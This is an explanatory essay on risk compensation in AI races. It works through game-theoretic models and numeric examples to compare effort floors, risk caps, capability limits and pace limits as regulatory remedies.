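# Minimum safety standards and risk caps as remedies for risk compensation in AI races

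## Why cheaper safety may not lower risk in a race

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The standard example is a driver who speeds up in a safer car. The extra speed can offset part or all of the safety gain, or even outweigh it. Some economists and AI researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the same pattern. If someone finds a cheap way to make AI systems more reliable, a company that had held back a powerful model for fear of an accident may release it and start on a more powerful one. Competitors close behind would give it an extra reason to do so.

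Governments could in principle stop this by setting minimum safety standards, capping the risk a developer may run, or limiting how capable AI systems may be and how fast they advance. Whether such rules would work depends on how developers would use the safety gain without them. Most careful work on that question uses small mathematical models of technology races.

### Races and equilibria

A race model is a simplified description, usually in a few equations, of several developers competing to build the same technology. Each developer chooses, for example, how fast to go or how much to spend on safety, and these choices together determine who wins and how likely a disaster is. The modeller then works out what each developer would choose to best serve its own interests.

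A developer's best response is the choice that serves it best, given its rivals' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, every developer is playing its best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium risk is the chance of disaster when developers make these choices, and it can be much higher than any of them would like.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known example in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Several firms each choose a level of safety, once. Cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning, but the winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids disaster. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins without disaster and 1 − e if it loses to a safe winner, where e measures how much it minds losing. Averaged over the possible winners, each firm's expected payoff is proportional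 to the winner's expected safety, so all the firms would gain if they were all more careful. But each has a reason to cut its own safety a little to improve its odds, which pushes its rivals to cut theirs and leads to a race to the bottom on safety.

The firms in that model face a safety-performance tradeoff, the set of capability and safety combinations open to a developer, where more of one means less of the other. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Mckay Jensen's summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes developers as splitting their spending between safety, which sets the probability of disaster, and performance, which sets how well they compete. "Cheaper safety" here means any advance that lets a developer reach the same capability at less risk. The developer can instead use the same advance to reach more capability at the same risk.

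### One developer on its own

The safety gain can disappear even without rivals. Trammell (2024), in *notes on risk compensation*, models a single AI lab that takes the state of safety research as given and then decides how capable a system to deploy. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety progress. The accumulated hazard, C/S, therefore rises with capability and falls with safety progress.

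The lab's payoff is zero if disaster strikes. If the world survives, the payoff is C + k, where k is the value of life without the technology, measured against the disaster. Trammell measures capability by the benefit it brings the lab, so that one more unit of C is worth exactly one more unit of payoff. The lab therefore maximises

expected payoff = (C + k) × e^(−C/S).

A small increase in C raises the first factor at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and shrinks the second at the proportional rate 1/S. The lab keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. (If S is smaller than k, the danger from even a little capability outweighs its benefit, so the lab deploys nothing.) Substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)).

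A lab with k = 0 considers life without AI as bad as the disaster. The probability of survival is then e^(−1), about 37%, whatever the level of safety progress S. If S doubles, the lab doubles its capability, so the hazard does not change.

Now let k = 0.5. At S = 1 the lab chooses C = 0.5 and survival is 61%. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1.5 and survival drops to 47%. If the lab had kept its capability at 0.5, survival would have risen to 78%. The lab accepts the larger chance of disaster in exchange for a larger prize because its expected payoff rises from 0.61 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 if it had kept its capability at 0.5.

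Safety progress backfires here because k is positive and fixed. When S doubles, the lab wants C + k to double, so C has to more than double (in the example it triples), and the hazard C/S rises. Survival improves with S only when k is negative, meaning the lab thinks life without AI is worse than the disaster. Trammell considers a positive k more typical and offers aviation as an analogy. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

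On Trammell's economic reading of the result, S is misnamed, because safety progress acts like a cut in the price of capability. Doubling S lets the lab have twice as much C at any given survival probability. Suppose capability is carrots and survival is potatoes. A shopper who finds carrots cheaper will probably buy more carrots, but may or may not buy more potatoes, so a government that wants people to eat more potatoes should not fund better carrot farming.

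The 37% figure depends on the particular formula. If survival is 1 − C²/S instead, a lab with k = 0 keeps the probability of survival at two thirds. The probability stays flat under both formulas because both assume that an advance in safety helps highly capable systems enough for the lab to scale up and be no worse off. Trammell therefore suggests looking for advances that make the medium-capability system a lab was already going to deploy much safer, without doing the same for the more capable system it thought too dangerous to deploy.

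The result also depends on timing, because the lab in the model chooses its capability after the safety work is done. If it had to choose before, the whole gain would go to survival. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they take time to react, and the world is safer until they do. Misjudgment can increase the danger without changing the pattern. If a lab believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it will choose C = 2S − k, and with k = 0 the chance of survival is 14% for any S.

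The argument depends most on the assumption that capability can rise forever. In practice, there is some level beyond which more capability is not worth its cost, even to a developer with no fear of disaster. Suppose that ceiling is at C = 1.5. The lab reaches it at S = 2, and further safety gains no longer lead it to increase capability. The figures below follow from Trammell's formula with k = 0.5.

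| Safety progress S | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 1.5 | Survival, ceiling of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 47% | 1.5 | 47% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 42% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 39% | 1.5 | 83% |

With a ceiling, the chance of survival first falls and then rises as safety work progresses. Trammell thinks this U-shaped pattern is typical and fits aviation, where flying more recklessly would gain passengers very little and further safety work has made each flight much safer. In general, Trammell guesses that compensation is usually only partial. More-than-full compensation becomes a serious possibility when life without the technology is better than the disaster and the developer is also operating far below its ceiling.

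### What rivals add

A small extension of Trammell's formula shows the simplest effect of competition. Two developers replace the one, each collects the benefit of its own capability, and a disaster at either ruins both, so the hazard becomes (C₁ + C₂)/S. When deciding whether to add capability, each counts the risk to its own payoff but ignores the equal risk to its rival's. Each developer's best response is still S − k, whatever the other does. With k = 0, survival is now 14%, whereas someone choosing for both would have kept it at 37%, and raising S changes neither figure. With k = 0.5, raising S from 1 to 2 lowers survival from 37% to 22%.

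Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this neglected loss the hazard externality. The two-developer example leaves out the contest to come first, and Gan's results suggest that the contest matters more. Gan models three labs that each put half of their computing power into capability research. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the hazard externality together can explain a lab passing up a reduction of about 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan assumed the racing speed and then fitted the strength of the contest to match it, so the result describes what racing at that speed would imply and is not a measurement of real labs.

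Competition also means that a lab can no longer ensure survival by staying out. In the one-developer model, a lab with S below k deploys nothing, and everyone survives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each moves resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

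In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled the effect of a safety breakthrough in a race. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, presents the problem as a puzzle. In its scenario, researchers find a way to align many AI systems with human values with little loss of performance. Every company and government learns about it, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

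The model uses a curve that plots the best performance available at each level of safety. The breakthrough lifts the curve, so a company that keeps its performance unchanged ends up safer. But a company that accepts more risk can now expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster, and so can its rivals. Each trades safety for performance along the new curve, which can cancel the entire safety gain. Modeling Cooperation notes that worrying amounts of risk compensation can occur without competition, as in Trammell's case, and that competition often increases them.

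The model has its own version of the ceiling, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, a level of performance so high that going further is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot convert a safety gain into capability, so any such gain lowers risk. Because companies well short of the boundary can make that conversion, a small advance may do nothing for their total safety, which improves only when safety has become cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. Safety research therefore helps most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. If a safety technique opens up new kinds of system, the boundary could move and some compensation would occur even there, though Modeling Cooperation expects less of it.

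Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a related result for computing power, which developers can use to improve either safety or performance. Making it cheaper raises or lowers safety depending on whether safety or performance grows faster as developers use more of it. A funder does better, under many parameter values, to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will give up less safety to keep pace.

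The two accounts differ in how much they emphasize the possibility that a safety advance makes things worse overall. Modeling Cooperation describes this as an edge case, "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires an advance that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins. Trammell's model has only one lab, so it needs no rule about winners, but its formula, e^(−C/S), also assumes an advance that works at every level of capability. That assumption is doubtful, because a technique that makes today's chatbots more reliable may do little for a much more capable system. If so, a developer cannot trade the whole safety gain for more capability. Partial compensation therefore seems the safer default, though full or more-than-full compensation is possible for advances that keep working as capability grows.

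States may behave like companies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when rival states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, it will cut corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. When the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer. As in the aeroplane case, fear had stopped them from using the dangerous option.

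A more recent model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a more hopeful answer. Two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves along the threshold. Faster safety progress (a higher g) widens the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrows the range in which racing is.

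Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and the danger is a constant 0.45 per unit of time whenever the leader is above the threshold. Under Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, pacing can be an equilibrium if 0.45 is at least (1 − g) × 1, and racing can be one if 0.45 is at most (1 − g) × 2. Only racing qualifies at g = 0.5, and only pacing at g = 0.8. When the threshold moves quickly, a firm that follows it gives up little growth, so the extra growth from racing no longer justifies the danger.

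Trammell's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their models treat safety progress differently. In Trammell's formula, only zero capability is riskless, and progress makes every higher level somewhat less risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress raises the level that firms can reach without any risk. It is an open question which model better describes AI, and the answer probably depends on the technique. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's more optimistic model, cheaper safety does not guarantee lower risk. When the danger grows in proportion to the distance above that riskless level, racing can remain an equilibrium with safety progress arbitrarily close to top speed, provided the danger grows slowly enough. Over a middle range of conditions, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so firms can get stuck in the worse one.

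### Developers who hold nothing back

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that risk compensation may not apply to AI. The commenter argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people are holding back a lot from what they could achieve if they had no worries about safety. The commenter did not see such restraint in AI and thought it might never appear. Developers who are already going as fast as they can are at the ceiling described above. They have no restraint to relax, so safety work lowers risk without leading them to take more.

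The commenter added that even in a more restrained world, the main danger might be the one developer who thinks the risk is small and presses ahead. A lot of technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it might reduce that danger too.

Trammell largely conceded the point about the present, replying that developers showed little restraint in 2024 and so mostly did not meet the condition of being far below the ceiling. But Trammell saw a good chance of that changing. If developers become able to build systems that promise enormous benefits and carry large risks, fear of disaster could keep them far below what they would otherwise deploy, and compensation would then be strong. Trammell also agreed that research that informs people about risk, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, works differently from research that makes the system itself safer.

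The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's safety bar (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). This is restraint in Trammell's sense. Better safety techniques might have let the model clear the bar and go on sale, which is how compensation could work. But we can't infer from one shelved model how far below the ceiling the company is.

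Even if one company's restraint is real, it may do little to hold back the industry. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios concluded that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

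People in a race may also respond to danger less than the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the maximum private risk across three treatments. Players' unsafe choices followed their changing positions in the competition, not the level of risk. If AI companies behave the same way, a fall in risk will not by itself tempt them to go faster, and cheaper safety is worth more than Trammell's formula implies. But an idealised game is weak evidence about companies with safety teams and billions of dollars at stake. The finding is also only partly reassuring, because developers who ignore a fall in danger will presumably ignore a rise too.

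I would not treat the objection as settled either way.

The case that matters for policy is a developer that holds back partly out of fear and would hold back less if safety became cheaper. A binding rule, one stricter than what the developer would have chosen anyway, changes that developer's options. In the table above, survival fell from 47% to 42% without a ceiling on capability and rose to 69% with one. The arithmetic is the same whether high costs or a regulator imposes the ceiling. But few rules limit capability so directly, and a developer may offset the gain in some other way. When safety gets cheaper, which binding rules turn the gain into lower equilibrium risk, and which ones still let developers offset it?

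## Four things a rule can fix: effort, risk, capability or pace

Whether a binding rule stops developers from trading away a safety gain depends on what the rule holds fixed, because they can still adjust everything else. Most proposed AI rules hold one of four things fixed: effort, risk, capability or pace.

An effort floor sets a minimum input to safety, such as a share of computing power, a number of staff or a period of testing. A risk cap sets the highest acceptable probability of disaster. A capability limit sets how capable a system may be, and a pace limit sets how fast capability may rise.

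| Rule | What it fixes | What developers can still change | What an inspector has to observe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort floor | The least a developer may put into safety | Capability, speed, and how well the effort works | Where money, staff or computing power really go |
| Risk cap | The highest acceptable probability of disaster | Capability and effort, as long as the risk stays under the cap | The risk itself |
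| Capability limit | The highest capability a system may have | Safety effort | What systems can do, including unreleased ones |
| Pace limit | The fastest permitted rise in capability | Safety effort, and how far capability eventually goes | What systems can do at several dates |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a longer list of rules for a single AI lab and describes what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one. The regulator can enforce a full pause by checking that no computing power trains or improves models. A minimum safety share is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to know which computing counts as safety research. A risk cap requires an estimate of the hazard itself, which outside assessors would have to supply.

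One recent proposal mixes several kinds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the US government four options:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research
- a ban on using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ends
- a cap on the existential risk each company may run, for example 1% a month

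The group calls all but the last of these "imperfect proxies" for what it really wants to lower, which is risk.

### Two meanings of "minimum safety standard"

People use "minimum safety standard" for both effort floors and risk caps. A law might require a minimum amount of safety work, which is an effort floor, or it might require the finished system to reach a minimum level of safety. The second requirement is a risk cap, because setting a minimum level of safety also sets a maximum level of risk.

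*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes an AI system by two numbers, its performance and its safety. A safety standard in that model therefore applies to the safety level the product reaches, regardless of how much the developer spent on it, so the paper's results are more relevant to risk caps than to spending requirements.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* keeps effort and outcome apart, which makes it possible to see how much the difference matters. A developer that puts computing power X into safety gets

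s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so that the probability is s/(1 + s). A measures how productive safety work is, and α how strongly safety responds to more computing power. The last factor makes safety harder to achieve as performance p rises, and θ sets how much harder.

Let α = 0.5 and θ = 1, and take a developer with s = 9, which means a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles its performance without changing its safety effort, s falls to 4.5 and the chance falls to 82%. An effort floor set at its current level would allow this, since its effort has not changed. A rule requiring a 90% chance would make it either quadruple the computing power it gives to safety or give up the extra performance.

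Now suppose a research advance doubles A. With effort and performance unchanged, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to 95%. Under the effort floor, the developer can double its performance and return to 90%, or raise performance further and end up less safe than before the advance. Under the 90% standard, it can keep its performance and cut its safety computing to a quarter of its previous level, but it can't fall below 90%. Both rules let the developer give up the safety gain, but only the standard caps the resulting risk.

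### Sorting the hard cases

A law that makes developers spend a tenth of each model's budget on testing sets an effort floor, however bad the test results are. If the law also forbids release until the model passes, the release condition works as a risk cap. The spending requirement then matters only for developers who could have passed while spending less.

A large enough floor can turn into a pace limit. The AI Futures Project's example shares, 70% for customers and 25% for safety, leave 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable, and most of the restraint comes from that small remainder. Gan separates this from what he calls a safety floor, which takes computing power from customers, leaves capability research alone, and so doesn't delay any new model. Two laws requiring a 25% safety share could therefore have quite different effects, depending on where the 25% comes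 from.

A required safety score works as a risk cap if it tracks the probability of disaster, but many scores would track it badly. Suppose the rule allows one serious failure per million tasks. A company that goes from a million tasks a day to ten million can expect ten times as many failures with the same score. The rule fixes failures per task but not the number of tasks, so a safer system can still lead to more accidents if it is used more.

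A limit on training compute, the computing power used to build a model, limits capability indirectly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models performance as a productivity factor multiplied by the developer's compute raised to a power. A compute limit fixes compute but not the productivity factor. If better algorithms double that factor, performance doubles under the same limit, and the regulator has to lower the limit to keep capability where it was.

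Limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research is looser still, because the total keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's scenario. At that rate, a lab that cuts its research share from a half to an eighth will have as much research computing a year later as it had before the cut. Such a rule slows the lab down but doesn't cap its capability.

A required pause sets the pace to zero, so while it lasts it also limits capability to its current level. Its later effects depend on what developers accumulate in the meantime. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the lab resumes with more compute and passes through later levels of capability faster than it would have without the pause. If the pause ends only when the developer has shown that its system is safe enough, the rule is a risk cap, and the pause is the consequence of failing to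 meet it.

### A race small enough to solve

The simplest way to compare the rules is to apply them to the same race. The race below is an original illustration, not a published model, but its main parts have precedents. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also sets each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. Its main version multiplies the developers' separate chances of avoiding disaster to get the overall chance.

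Two developers choose their capabilities, C₁ and C₂, at the same time. Developer 1 wins with probability C₁/(C₁ + C₂), and developer 2 wins otherwise. The probability of survival is again e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S). The winner gets a prize worth 1 if the world survives. The loser gets nothing, and after a disaster neither gets anything. Developer 1's expected payoff is therefore

C₁/(C₁ + C₂) × e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S).

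A small increase in C₁ raises its chance of winning at the proportional rate 1/C₁ − 1/(C₁ + C₂). The same increase lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. Developer 1 does best where the two rates are equal:

1/C₁ − 1/(C₁ + C₂) = 1/S.

Developer 2 faces the same condition with the subscripts swapped. When both choose the same capability C, the left side becomes 1/C − 1/(2C) = 1/(2C), so in equilibrium C = S/2. The total hazard is then (S/2 + S/2)/S = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), about 37%, for every value of S.

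Trammell's single lab with k = 0 also ended up at 37%, but it got there by turning safety progress into a bigger prize. Here the prize is fixed, and extra capability only helps a developer beat its rival. Since the rival adds just as much, each developer still wins half the time and gains nothing from the added danger.

With N developers, the condition becomes 1/C − 1/(NC) = 1/S, which gives C = S(N − 1)/N. The total hazard is then N − 1, again regardless of S, so the chance of survival is 14% with three developers and 5% with four.

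### Doubling S under each rule

Suppose an effort floor forces developers to do enough extra safety work to double S from 1 to 2. Each developer responds by raising its capability from 0.5 to 1, and survival stays at 37%. The result is the same if the floor was already in place and a research breakthrough doubles S. In both cases the rule doesn't limit capability, so developers raise it enough to cancel the whole safety gain.

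Now suppose the rule limits each developer's capability to 0.25. Without the limit, each would choose 0.5 at S = 1 and 1 at S = 2, so both developers go right up to it in either case. The total hazard is 0.5 at S = 1, for a survival probability of 61%. When S doubles, the developers can't raise capability in response, so all of the safety gain goes to lower risk. The hazard halves to 0.25 and survival rises to 78%.

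At S = 1, a risk cap of 0.25 on each developer's own hazard, C/S, has the same effect as the capability limit, because both hold each developer to C = 0.25. If S doubles, the risk cap, unlike the capability limit, lets each developer reach C = 0.5 with a hazard of 0.25. Each developer does so because more capability still improves its chance of winning. The total hazard remains 0.5 and survival remains 61%.

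| Rule | Capability each, S = 1 | Survival, S = 1 | Capability each, S = 2 | Survival, S = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0.5 | 37% | 1 | 37% |
| Effort floor | 0.5 | 37% | 1 | 37% |
| Capability limit of 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Risk cap of 0.25 each | 0.25 | 61% | 0.5 | 61% |

A binding risk cap stops developers from undoing the safety they already have, but it doesn't lower risk when safety becomes easier to achieve, because developers use the gain to increase capability until risk is back at the cap. For risk to fall, the regulator has to tighten the cap as safety gets easier.

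The capability limit looks better here only because the example considers good news about safety. Suppose instead that safety turns out to be harder than everyone thought, and S is 0.5. The capability limit then has no effect, because the developers would choose 0.25 each anyway. The total hazard is 1, and survival falls back to 37%. Under the risk cap, they have to cut their capability to 0.125 each, and survival stays at 61%. A capability limit therefore lets risk rise or fall with the difficulty of safety, which a risk cap prevents.

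Gan finds the same contrast over time and compares it to the question in economics of whether a regulator should fix a price or a quantity. Rules that divide up computing power fix the dates at which a lab reaches each level of capability, and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling instead holds the risk fixed and delays the lab for longer if safety research is less productive. A ceiling that causes a year of delay at the productivity Gan assumes would cause 25 months of delay if safety research were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government worried about foreign rivals might well abandon such a ceiling before the delay was over, and the risk would then no longer be fixed.

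The level of a rule matters as well as its kind. With two developers, each one's hazard in the free race is 0.5 whatever the value of S, so a risk cap above 0.5 never binds. A loose capability limit, however, can start to bind as S rises and safety becomes easier to achieve. A limit of 0.75 has no effect at S = 1, where each developer wants only 0.5. At S = 2, each would choose 1 without the limit, and holding them to 0.75 raises the chance of survival from 37% to 47%. A capability limit that changes nothing today could therefore still be worth having if people expect safety to get easier.

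New entrants weaken any rule that applies to each developer separately. Four developers who each run the permitted hazard of 0.25 produce a total hazard of 1, and survival falls from 61% to 37%. That is still much better than the 5% in an unregulated race among four. But to limit total risk, a regulator would have to cap the total hazard and divide it among the developers.

### Why both developers would accept a limit

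At S = 1, the common limit raises the chance that the prize survives from 37% in the free race to 61%. Each developer still wins half the time, so its expected payoff rises from 0.184 to 0.303. Both would vote for the limit, though each would also gain by secretly exceeding it while the other complied.

The example makes agreement look easier than it would be. Because the prize has a fixed size, the developers lose nothing by building less capable systems, as long as their rivals do the same. They would prefer a capability limit barely above zero. Real developers also want capability for reasons other than beating rivals, since better systems earn more and do more good.

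Suppose instead that the prize is worth the winner's own capability rather than 1. In the free race, each developer now chooses C = 1.5 × S, so the total hazard is 3 and survival is 5%. The developers still prefer a common limit, but their payoff is now highest at C = S/2 rather than at the lowest possible limit. At S = 1, that limit is 0.5 each and survival is 37%. If S doubles, they will want the limit doubled too, so survival will stay at 37%.

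Safety advances lower risk under a capability limit only if the regulator doesn't raise the limit in response. This is a serious problem, because every advance gives the regulated companies a reasonable-sounding argument for raising it. If the regulator always agrees, the limit will have exactly the same effect as a risk cap.

### Pace

The example doesn't include time, so it can't represent a pace limit directly. Pace is capability gained per unit of time. On any given date, a pace limit works like a capability limit, but it rises on a schedule. If safety improves faster than the limit rises, each new level of capability arrives with more protection than the last, but if safety improves more slowly, the limit only postpones the danger.

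Slowing down also prolongs exposure to danger, an effect that is missed when capability is treated as a one-off choice. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of using a system of a given capability for another month, from step hazard, the danger of moving up to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower progress involves the same steps but more months at each level, so it lowers total risk only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure. Gan's version of the compute floors stretches an 18-month period of rapid progress to 30 months. If safety research produced nothing in that time, the floors would make a catastrophe about five percentage points more likely.

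For this reason, how developers use the time matters as much as how much of it they get. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming it. This doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. A rule written that way combines a pace limit with something closer to an effort floor if the evaluators check the work, or a risk cap if they check the result.

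*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small version. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

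A one-time delay of six weeks moves every later date back by up to six weeks but leaves the pace after that unchanged. A repeated wait, imposed before each new model can help build the next one, slows the pace itself, by an amount that depends on how fast the company would otherwise go. If the company needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the one before, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days at most, and to less if useful work continues with the older model in the meantime. If AI help later cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait could more than double the cycle, to 24 days. The wait would therefore slow the company most when it was moving fastest, which is probably when slowing down is most useful. But it limits only how often the company can improve its models, not by how much, so the company has a reason to take bigger steps.

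### How much depends on the formulas

The result for the effort floor depends heavily on the formulas. In the example, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two capabilities, and the hazard depends only on capability divided by S. If S doubles and both developers double their capability, the odds and the hazard do not change. The developers face the same problem on a larger scale, so they settle at the same risk.

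Some variations on the example follow the same logic. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* has an alternative version in which only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Both developers still choose S/2, and survival is 61% instead of 37%, whatever the value of S. The paper also includes a loss d to each developer if disaster strikes. Adding that loss to the original example makes the total hazard 1/(1 + 2d), so survival is 61% when d = 0.5. Developers with more to lose are more careful, but cheaper safety still doesn't raise the chance of survival.

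Other changes break it. If capability has a ceiling, as in Trammell's model, and we set it at 0.5, an effort floor that raises S from 1 to 2 increases the chance of survival from 37% to 61%. This is the most favourable case for effort floors.

Survival can also fall far below 37%. Suppose the odds depend on the gap between the developers instead of the ratio, so that each unit of lead multiplies a developer's odds against its rival by about 2.7. The contest in Gan's race model has this form, with the lead measured in months. In the two-developer example, neither developer takes any risk while S is below 2, because a small lead adds more danger than it is worth. Above 2, each wants to lead the other by a fixed amount. They can't both do so, so each keeps taking more risk in response to the other until they reach a ceiling. If that ceiling is 3, an effort floor that raises S from 1.5 to 3 lowers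 survival from 100% to 14%.

A capability limit of 0.25 would keep survival at 85% in that case. This is far above 14% but below the 100% before the safety advance, because the limit had no effect until the advance gave the developers a reason to race. A capability limit guarantees that such an advance lowers risk only if the limit was already binding.

When a capability limit binds both before and after, its benefit depends only on a higher S making a system of given capability safer, not on who wins, how large the prize is or how much the developers fear disaster. The 61% and 78% figures depend on the exponential formula, but the direction of the change does not. A binding risk cap keeps risk constant under any formula, provided that the assessors can measure the risk. No such general result holds for an effort floor, whose effect can range from a full gain to a large loss. The result in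 Gan's calibrated race falls in between, because the labs offset part of a higher safety share by racing faster.

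## Minimum safety effort and how developers offset it

In the two-developer race, an effort floor did not change risk, because the developers added capability until they had offset the whole safety gain. That model leaves out time, but real developers need time to add capability. Gan's race model includes time, and in it an effort floor lowers risk, though by less than it would if developers kept to their old speed.

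### Three labs in an 18-month race

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Three labs each have a stock of computing power that doubles every six months. Each lab divides its stock among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At baseline, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

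More computing power for research speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns, so a lab has to quadruple its computing power to double its speed. Progress also accelerates as AI gets better at doing the research. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. A lab at baseline speed needs about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, Q, and the hazard in any month is

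hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−Q).

As before, the state hazard comes from using the current system and the step hazard from moving up to a stronger one. A year of safety research at the baseline share adds 1.03 to Q, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. Extra computing power has diminishing returns here too. Gan assumes half of the baseline learning needs no computing power of its own and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share fivefold, from 5% to 25%, therefore makes labs learn only 1.62 times as fast.

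If no lab has caused a catastrophe by the end of the takeoff, each lab has a business of a certain value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5. Each lab chooses its capability research share to maximise its expected payoff, allowing for the chance of catastrophe and its own impatience. The model fixes each lab's safety share in advance.

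The baseline scenario assumes that the race ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a government cap on each company's risk would lower it to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% figure as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The effect sizes below therefore depend on two judgments by one group. Gan also models the race with a 25% baseline risk, but tests higher safety shares only in the 75% scenario.

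### Raising the safety share

Suppose a regulator makes every lab raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, and the labs take the extra from serving customers. If they kept capability research at 50%, Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%. Instead, they raise capability research to 75%, all that remains after the safety minimum, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%.

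More productive safety research has a similar effect. Gan calls the knowledge gained from a month of safety research the safety yield. If the yield were 25% higher and the labs kept the same speed, risk would fall to 63%. But the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%. The table shows both kinds of improvement. Gan reports all the figures except the last column, which is simple arithmetic, and the unchanged-speed risks for the two higher safety shares, which follow from his formulas.

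| Change from baseline | Capability research share | Risk if speed did not change | Risk after labs respond | Part of the gain given back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
| Safety share of 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share of 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Yield 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| Yield 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Yield twice as high | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

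At baseline, a lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. When safety research goes better, an extra month removes less danger, which no longer justifies the lost ground. The labs then speed up by putting more computing power into capability research, until another month of delay would again lower the hazard by 0.083 or they run out of computing power.

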